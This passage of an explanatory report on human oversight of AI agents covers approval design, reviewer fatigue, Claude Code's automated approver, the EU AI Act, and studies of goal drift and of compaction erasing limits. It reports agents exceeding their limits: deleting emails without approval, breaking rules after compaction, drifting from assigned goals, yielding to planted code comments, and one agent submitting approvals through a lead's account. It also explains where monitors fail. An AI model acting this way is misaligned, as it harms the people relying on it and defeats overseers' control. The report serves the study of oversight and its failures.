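| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts more than halved unsafe approvals, mostly by giving reviewers more information. The benefit of arranging that information better is uncertain. Between the last two interfaces, the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these interfaces.

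Mitchell and colleagues agree that reviewers need better tools but argue that tools alone are not enough. An explanation helps only if the reviewer still has the attention and knowledge to evaluate it, and it can also lead reviewers to trust the agent more than they should. No interface can make up for a reviewer who has been answering prompts all day or doesn't understand the work. In their view, organisations need to change how they assign and schedule reviewing.

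The worry about unearned trust has some experimental support. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One person ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the basket contained only two.

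Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples were small, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a firm that judged a new interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

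Better prompts also take longer to read. At about 33 seconds per request, reviewing all 1,000 of the storage firm's agent's requests with Hossain and colleagues' best interface would take more than nine hours. At the rates in their study, the reviewer would refuse about 140 harmless requests and still approve one of the five dangerous ones. These estimates assume that the reviewer would remain as attentive for nine hours as the study's volunteers, who made only 12 decisions each and saw unsafe requests half the time.

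## Designing approval: which actions to review, when and by whom

Some users turn approval off to avoid reviewing every request. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking for approval of everything can be less safe than asking rarely. Suppose that five of the storage agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter passes 20 requests to the manager, including four of the five. If she catches 60 per cent of the dangerous requests in that short list, she stops 2.4 on average. If she reads all 1,000 and catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops 0.7. The firm is therefore better off with the filter, even though it lets one dangerous request through unseen. The 60 per cent is an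 assumption, although people did about that well in Yan's short study. The result also depends heavily on what the filter selects, so the firm first has to decide which actions a person should review.

### Which actions need a person

The main criteria for deciding which actions a human should review are whether the action is reversible, how much harm it could do, and how likely it is to be wrong. Singapore's official framework for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a boundary.

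The blogger Changkun sorts actions mainly by reversibility. Reading needs no approval, and edits that are easy to undo need only a log. Emails and support tickets go to a reviewer in batches, while data deletion, payments and releases to live systems always need a person's approval. The table below applies similar tiers to the storage firm and adds one for actions that nobody can approve during the task.

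| Tier | Storage agent's action | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads bills, lists files | None; the harness keeps a log |
| Easy to undo | Labels files, moves backups to an archive | An employee checks the day's changes afterwards |
| Hard to take back | Emails departments to ask which backups they need | An employee reads the batch before it goes out |
| Irreversible | Deletes backups for good | A named manager approves the exact list beforehand |
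| Forbidden | Deletes files under legal hold, changes its own permissions | The software refuses without asking anyone |

The same command can belong in different tiers. As Changkun points out, a deletion is reversible in a project that keeps its history but irreversible in cloud storage that keeps no earlier versions. To assign the right tier, the harness therefore needs the firm's storage configuration as well as the command.

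Reversibility is also a poor guide to how much an action matters. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but usually harmless, whereas moving the live customer database to a slow archive is reversible but could take the firm's website down for a day. Even reading can do permanent harm if the agent opens private records it had no reason to see.

A rough calculation can combine these criteria. If *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer would catch the harm, and *L* is the loss it would cause, then asking about the action is worth

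*p* × *c* × *L*

Suppose one deletion request in 200 would destroy records worth $100,000, and the manager would catch 60 per cent of such requests. Each prompt is then worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $300. If a mistaken move to the archive costs $50 to reverse, a prompt before each move is worth only 15 cents at the same rates, less than the value of half a minute of the manager's time. Each additional prompt may also lower the catch rate, *c*, for all the others, which is another reason to drop prompts that are worth little.

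The firm will rarely know *p*, but it can look for signs that *p* is high. For example, an agent that normally deletes 40 files at a time might ask to delete 4,000. The agent could also report that it is unsure, but this helps only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Assigning actions to tiers introduces errors. Yan built a program in which a language model reads each tool's description and labels its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where users had prohibited a whole category of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Having a person review the model's low-confidence labels reduced the 14 per cent only to 11, because many of the wrong labels were high-confidence. A firm with only a few tools can label them by hand, which is probably safer.

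### Standing rules that leave the decision for later

Users can set the tiers themselves. In Yan's study, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before supervising the agent's simulated day. They blocked 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 per cent for the participants who approved every action individually, even though deciding calmly and in advance ought to produce stricter limits.

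Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

It isn't clear why these participants approved so many prompts. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts but can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

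The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A standing rule protects people if it leaves nothing to decide later, so the storage firm should write "never" for files under legal hold and use "ask" only when the answer depends on the circumstances.

### Approving a plan, a batch or a single action

A reviewer can approve one action, a batch of related actions or a whole plan. People seem to review plans most carefully, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. But reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes after writing it.

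In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions step by step, some could do both, and some neither.

In one task, the plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. No participants completed this task correctly when they couldn't edit the plan, compared with 10 to 13 per cent when they could. In another task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the agent's steps raised the success rate from 3–6 per cent to about 23 per cent. In both tasks, involvement helped when it came at the stage where the mistake occurred, but most participants still failed.

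Participants also made the agent's plan slightly worse, on average, when they edited it in three tasks where it was already perfect. Many participants trusted the flawed plans, and neither form of involvement made their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people each use one of several strategies to supervise an agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Reviewing a plan therefore seems useful for correcting misunderstandings but a poor substitute for checking the dangerous step itself.

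Checks partway through a task can also save work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that people who find a bad result retrace the steps to find the first error, correct it and have the agent redo the rest. If an agent gets each step right 91 per cent of the time, it completes a 12-step task without error only 32 per cent of the time (0.91¹²). Checking only at the end therefore often means redoing a lot of work, while checking every step wastes the user's time on correct steps.

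Zhou and colleagues calculated where to place checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, then tested them with 48 people. Tasks took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the checkpoints. Most of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which checkpoints shortened by about 29 per cent, while tasks with late errors took 4.5 per cent longer. Changkun cites this study as evidence for placing checks at irreversible steps, but Zhou and colleagues placed checkpoints to save time and did not test whether they prevented irreversible harm.

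Reviewing actions in batches is a compromise between reviewing a whole plan and reviewing each action. The agent groups related changes, and the reviewer sees them together. The storage manager could see 4,000 deletions grouped by department and notice that two of them would remove both copies of the customer records. But she would need the option to reject part of the batch. If she can only accept or reject all 4,000 deletions, she has to weigh one doubtful folder against the savings from all the others.

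Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A manager who refuses to let an agent delete a particular backup may mean that this backup matters, or that the agent should stop trying to save money by deleting records. If the software records only "no", the agent may reasonably try to delete the next backup.

For the storage firm, this suggests approving a plan first, letting the agent carry out the reversible steps, and approving the deletion separately. Approving the plan doesn't cover the deletion, because a valid approval has to cover the exact action and "delete old backups" doesn't identify the files.

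### What to put in front of the reviewer

Most products give reviewers the least information in the approval prompts they show most often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that the most detailed displays, such as line-by-line comparisons and written plans, accompany requests to approve file edits and whole plans. Requests to approve a single command are much more common and usually show only the command.

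Displays that help reviewers understand more also demand more effort. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw a short description answered 57 per cent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for those who saw the combined effect of the agent's actions. Reported workload also rose with the fuller display, from 27 to 43 on a standard scale. The extra effort is reasonable for 20 requests a month but would be hard to sustain for 1,000.

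Designers also have to decide whether to show reviewers the agent's own reasons. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing why the system considers a step appropriate, which can expose a misunderstanding. But a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their display from a monitor that never reads the agent's account, and let the reviewer judge whether the effect broke the user's restriction. A firm could add the agent's reasons below those facts, labelled as the agent's, so that reviewers first see what will happen.

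### Review after the fact

For actions that are easy to undo, the agent can act first and a person can check later. The harness or storage service saves the current state before the agent changes it, and a reviewer who finds a mistake restores the saved version. Google Cloud has proposed bundling an agent's actions so that people can reverse each bundle as a unit. This avoids leaving a task half undone, for example with the files back in place but the index still listing them as archived.

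A firm can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while. The storage service could mark the backups as deleted and hide them, then erase them after 30 days. Keeping them for that month would cost the firm another $11,000, but it could recover the customer records if someone noticed in time that they were missing.

Someone has to notice the mistake before the 30 days end, and people are not good at this when nothing looks broken. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily recognised visible failures but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. A missing backup causes no visible failure, so the firm might discover the loss only when a customer asks about an order from two years ago, long after the 30 days.

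A firm can't reliably roll back an action once its effects are outside the firm's control. Restoring a file doesn't make an outsider forget what it contained, and the firm can apologize for an email but can't unsend it. The firm may recover a payment if the recipient cooperates, but it can't count on that. A later review of these actions can identify who was responsible and improve the rules, but only a check beforehand can prevent the harm.

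### Protecting the reviewer's attention

Mitchell and colleagues collected measures that could keep reviewers alert and called for tests on AI agents. Most of the measures come from research on other kinds of automation, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

A firm can have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The storage manager might list the backups she considers safe to delete, then compare her list with the agent's. This should make reviewers less likely to defer to the agent, and it gives the firm a record of disagreements to study. It also takes much longer than clicking "yes", so it suits only the few decisions in the irreversible tier. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance on AI, so a firm may have to make this step mandatory.

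A firm can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and counting how many get approved. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used this method and found a failure that approval rates alone would not have shown. The study didn't test whether planting errors regularly makes people more careful, but there is reason to expect some benefit. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer should refuse one in 200. If the firm plants another 45, she should refuse about one in 21, so she has more reason to read each request. The software must block the planted requests even if she approves them.

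Breaks and rotation address fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, which is consistent with shorter sessions helping, but the study did not assign anyone to take breaks. Rotation might also preserve skill if reviewers sometimes do the underlying work themselves. An employee who sorts backups by hand one week a month would be more likely to recognise an important folder, but she would do that week's work more slowly than the agent.

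Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved. If the storage manager's bonus depends on the cloud bill, someone responsible for the firm's records should approve the deletions. The software also has to maintain this separation. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes accepted after the firm began enforcing this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

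Firms could also monitor how people review, for instance by checking whether they decide faster as requests get more complicated. Such measures are easy to misread. In the public software projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. This is not clear evidence of growing care, because it includes the time a request spent waiting, and approvals rose over the same period. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

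### The automated approver in Claude Code

Another model can do much of the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode sends an action through up to three stages, which Anthropic described when it introduced the mode in March 2026:

1. **Permission rules.** Reading, searching and other actions that can't change anything go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Narrow rules written by the user still apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the later stages.
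2. **A fast filter.** A model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block in case of doubt. Most actions pass here.
3. **Reasoning.** If the filter objects, the model examines the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The model that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Withholding tool results keeps planted instructions away from the model, while a separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. However, the model therefore lacks some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the model doesn't have the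 information to determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full process on three sets of actions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

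The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can clear an action but can't catch one that the filter missed. It reduced the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but let more dangerous ones through. If these rates held for the storage agent's 1,000 requests, the process would block about 4 of the 995 harmless ones and miss 0.85 of the 5 dangerous ones on average. No human reviewer in the studies so far comes close to matching both rates.

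The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it corresponds to about nine of only 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since every case came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. An automated check might also be more likely to miss those unnoticed actions. The later test with planted commands had a somewhat lower miss rate of 11 per cent.

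In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had read the user's consent too broadly. A loosely worded request could mislead it, and so could an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

This weakness matters most for people who used to review carefully. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts.

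### Whether an automated check is still human authorisation

There is a good case that a human has still authorised an action when an automated check approves it. People often authorise actions in advance by rule. A shop manager who has told staff to grant refunds under $50, for example, doesn't need to approve each one. Users of auto mode set the task, and they can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. An automated check can also help keep an action within what a human delegated, as Surapani and colleagues require, by blocking whatever the agent has added on its own initiative. It may even respect the user's wishes better than a prompt does, because a user who absent-mindedly clicks "yes" exercises very little judgement.

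However, a remark like "can we fix this?" needs a lot of interpretation, unlike the refund rule, which needs almost none. When the automated check treats such a remark as permission, no human has decided to allow the action, although it will be logged as having passed review. OpenAI's rules say models should not treat a prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself, and an automated approver comes close to doing that. Many users also never chose this arrangement, because auto mode is now the default. It comes with more than 20 blocking rules written by Anthropic, so an employee who changes nothing relies largely on Anthropic's idea of what is dangerous.

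Each argument is right about a different kind of action. If the manager has written that the agent may archive any backup older than a year, and the check confirms that a backup is 14 months old, the check is only applying permission she gave. If she has written "tidy up the storage", a check that approves a deletion is relying on a guess about what she would accept. Such a guess is useful for sorting requests, but it is weak grounds for an irreversible action. The storage firm could therefore let the check block any action but approve a permanent deletion only when a person has named the files.

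### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

A firm can change its level of review over time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10 calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. According to the report, people can't approve every step of a long task, and possible methods include approval beforehand, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Developers should start with stricter approval and relax it when data on the agent's performance justify doing so.

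Suppose, for example, that a health authority lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after they take effect, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

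This design depends heavily on the short list of treatments, which limits the harm a wrong prescription can do and so makes later review more defensible. For most of these treatments, a doctor who finds a mistake can presumably tell the patient to stop, but the same review schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill someone with the first dose.

If a physician finds no errors in a system's first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without an error about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 clean cases, the corresponding limit is 0.6 per cent. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 500. Graduated approval can therefore detect common faults before review is relaxed, but protecting against rare disasters requires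 another measure, such as restricting what the system can do.

These calculations assume that the physician catches every error. If reviewers miss many mistakes, the agent builds up a good record that it hasn't earned, and the firm relaxes review because of it. Salerno and colleagues warn of a similar problem with repeated approvals. Planted errors would help show how far to trust the record. A firm should also be wary of applying the record to a new version of the model or a different kind of task. For example, 500 correct moves to the archive show that the storage agent can archive files, but they are little evidence about whether to let it delete them.

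### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system safely.

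Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its clearest approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Changkun argues that when an output is truly irreversible, oversight before the action is the only way to comply. This is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, but the text allows other measures, such as a reliable way to stop the system in time.

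The EU has postponed the Act's start date for these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that tidies a firm's cloud storage would probably not count as high-risk even then, so the firm would still decide who approves deleting the backups.

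## Goal drift and the loss of limits during long tasks

The agent at the storage firm may work for hours before and after someone approves the deletion. The third premise of the control argument is that, throughout the task, the agent keeps to the goal and limits it was given. An agent could follow its instructions perfectly for fifty actions and still break them at the hundredth, and the premise would then be false.

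### Drift, lost limits and a new decision

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the goal a human set. Suppose the storage agent has instructions to cut the bill, but it keeps reading complaints about slow archives and moves more and more files back to faster, more expensive storage. After a month the bill is rising, although nobody has changed the agent's instructions.

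Loss of limits is the case in which the agent keeps its goal but no longer has the limits on it in view. The storage agent would still be cutting the bill, perhaps very efficiently, but the sentence about legal hold would have disappeared from its context. (If the firm never stated the limit at all, the first premise has failed, not the third.)

The firm may also decide halfway through that it wants speed and tell the agent so. In a log of the agent's actions, this could look just like drift, since the agent moves files to cheap storage and then moves them back, but here a human decided on the change. An agent that stuck to the old goal would now be at fault, so consistency alone is a poor measure of whether an agent is under control.

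### A simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by giving language models the job of portfolio manager at a fictional investment firm. The agent's standing instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each round, representing three months, the agent received market data and bought and sold stocks. One group of stocks suited its goal and another suited a competing goal, such as profit, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades instead of relying on what it said about its aims.

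They then put the agent under pressure by sending it news of rivals earning higher returns and emails from unhappy investors, though no message contained an instruction to change its goal. Once the agent had started to drift, they also sent it news articles praising the new direction.

All four models drifted from their goals. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the competing one completely. Such instructions would be risky outside a simulation. A storage firm that told its agent to care only about the bill would be more likely to lose its customer records.

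In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards low emissions, and then return to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. After the switch, they often bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

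Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Distance from the original instruction didn't explain much, because agents drifted far less when filler text of the same length replaced the temporary phase. Agents drifted more when the context contained more examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers advised against using their test to compare future models because the best agent already did too well on it.

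### Drift taken over from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a different score. For round *t*, let *A* be the money invested in stocks that fit the goal, *M* the money in stocks that fit the competing goal, and *B* the total budget. Then

drift in round *t* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *B*

If an agent whose goal is profit has a budget of $100 million and holds $70 million in profitable stocks and $30 million in low-emission ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.3. The earlier score added up everything the agent had bought during the test, so an early lapse counted until the end. This score depends on current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

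Over 30 rounds of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed about zero drift. This result alone would suggest that better models had solved goal drift.

Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 rounds. Each model could read the whole history, and the original goal was still in its instructions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered.

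The researchers also tested handovers after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within ten rounds, and it was the only model that stayed resistant across all the stock-trading tests. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

The wording of the goal explains part of this. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when its instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Without that sentence, some of the measured drift may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. Recovery also depended on the setting. Nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first in the queue despite pressure to go by medical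 need. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

Developers have since released successors to all these models, so the individual scores are weak evidence about agents in use at the end of 2026. The more lasting result is that a model's resistance to direct pressure didn't predict how it would behave after a handover. A firm might start a long task with a cheap model and pass the difficult part to a better one. If the cheap model had spent weeks moving backups to expensive storage, the better one might keep moving them, even with the $40,000 target at the top of its context.

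### Pressure that matches a model's values

Drift can also come from what a model learnt in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule that favoured one value over another. For example, a rule for payment software required the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of verifying the user again. In some runs the researchers placed comments opposing the rule in the code, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about an audit.

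GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often when the comments argued for security. A second model that looked for deliberate violations found none at the start and one in every run by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule requiring them to share raw user data when comments appealed to privacy, although they almost never broke it without such comments. These two models rarely gave up rules that protected security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, however, stopped anonymising user data when the comments said that anonymised data made predictions less accurate.

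An agent counted as violating a rule only if it did the work and replaced the rule with its own preference. Refusing the task didn't count, so the violations weren't the kind of objection to weak security that many people would want from an engineer. Anyone who can write a comment could also exploit this drift. For example, the storage agent might find a note in a backup folder saying that privacy law requires the deletion of old customer data. A model that favors privacy could be swayed by the note, even though the files are under legal hold.

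Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small projects that forced a choice between two options. Newer models have superseded the three in the study, and a different model might weigh the same values differently. Still, the rule was in the standing instructions the whole time, so keeping a limit there doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect it.

### How compaction removes limits

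Long tasks often produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness summarises the older parts, a step called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how it usually works:

1. The harness monitors the length of the context. Most harnesses start compaction when it reaches 90 to 95 per cent of the model's maximum.
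2. The harness asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise the work so far.
3. The harness discards the old context. It starts a new one with the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, the model summarises a context that already begins with a summary, so it can't recover anything that the earlier summary left out.

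The storage agent's summary might accurately record that the target is $40,000, that old backups cost $11,000 a month, that the list of backups is complete, and that the next step is to delete them, but omit the sentence about legal hold. The agent can resume work immediately from this summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The agent can continue without a prohibition, but it needs the prohibition to continue correctly. It can also reread its files to find out what it has done, whereas a rule typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

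Something like this may have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting emails, apparently after compaction had removed her rule. When she later asked about the rule, the agent said it remembered it and had violated it. Her question repeated the rule, so this answer doesn't show whether the rule was still in the agent's context when it deleted the emails.

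*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule requiring approval. The message that restarted the agent contained only an instruction to continue and didn't authorise any deletions.

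In a broader test by Wang and colleagues, summarising methods kept only 17 per cent of users' limits on average. With one method, 24 per cent of limits survived when users stated them casually, and up to 38 per cent survived when users stressed their importance or said how long they applied. Limits also survived more often in short conversations. These tests mostly used small or open models, and they were demanding because they put one rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material.

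Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project rules, such as using only data centres in the EU, in a long conversation. On average, 91 per cent of the rules survived one round of compaction, 62 per cent survived two and 46 per cent three. The model kept working with full confidence and broke rules that compaction had removed.

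Newer and larger models lose fewer limits, but the number lost varies widely between them. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about 0.5 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although both had explicit instructions to preserve the user's constraints. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

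Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before compaction. The summaries kept 81 per cent of them, compared with the earlier figure of 17 per cent. Many of these instructions described what to build, and the summaries lost only 6 per cent of those, but they lost 37 per cent of instructions about what the agent should leave alone. The 37 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to a firm that relies on an instruction such as "don't touch files under legal hold".

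The firm might not notice from the quality of the work that an agent has forgotten its limits, because the agent may do the task just as well as before, or even faster. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent.

### What agents do without their limits

A missing rule causes harm only if the agent then does what the rule forbade. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied how often this happens in 1,323 short episodes with seven models. In each episode with a rule, the agent received the rule, worked through harmless tasks and then got a request that it would normally fulfil by breaking the rule. No model broke a rule with the full conversation in view, but after one compaction agents did so in 30 per cent of episodes. Each rate comes from 189 episodes, since the total covers seven experimental conditions.

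Agents broke the rule in 0 per cent of cases when the summary contained it and in 38 per cent when the summary omitted it. These figures include some conversations to which Chen had added disruptive material. When three AI judges re-examined 81 episodes with compaction, the rates were almost the same, at 0 and 40 per cent.

Chen also swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A firm could therefore choose a careful agent and still make it break rules more often by having another model write its summaries.

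The increase in violations also depended on the kind of rule. Violations of local rules, such as bans on emailing anyone outside the company or spending more than $100, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as the norm against revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models learn such norms in training and usually follow them without a reminder, but they can't learn from general training which of a firm's files matter to a court case. A safety test that includes only obviously harmful requests would probably miss this problem.

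Chen's summaries were unusually short. When they could be up to 300 words, 88 per cent of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7 per cent of cases. The comparison with uncompacted text also used conversations of only about 5,900 tokens, so it does not show whether very long contexts weaken rules even without compaction.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, separated the effect of missing limits from other causes of trouble. Their 1,800 simulated runs covered five models and 16 kinds of ordinary work. In the main experiment, with 1,200 runs in six of these areas, they varied three factors independently:

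- **Goal pressure.** The instructions might add urgency, such as a deadline.
- **Missing limits.** A summary might replace the history and leave out what the agent must not do.
- **Unsafe opportunity.** The agent might have access to a tool that could carry out a forbidden action. A permitted way to proceed always remained.

The researchers counted a run as a loss of control only if the agent did something unauthorised that changed the simulated world. They did not count runs in which the agent only considered a forbidden action.

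| Limits in the agent's context | Unsafe action available | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No | 0% |
| Present | Yes | 9.3% |
| Missing | No | 0% |
| Missing | Yes | 55% |

Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent when the limits were missing and an unsafe action was available. The difference between 9.3 and 55 per cent is strong evidence that the missing limits mattered. The zeros are weaker evidence, because an agent with no way to carry out a forbidden action can't lose control under this definition.

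Ying and colleagues confirmed this in ten other kinds of work. Agents that were under pressure, could not see the limits and had an unsafe action available lost control in 62 per cent of 250 runs. Restoring the limits, with everything else unchanged, reduced this to 0 in another 250 runs. Visible limits don't always work so well, as the rate with them was 9.3 per cent in the main experiment.

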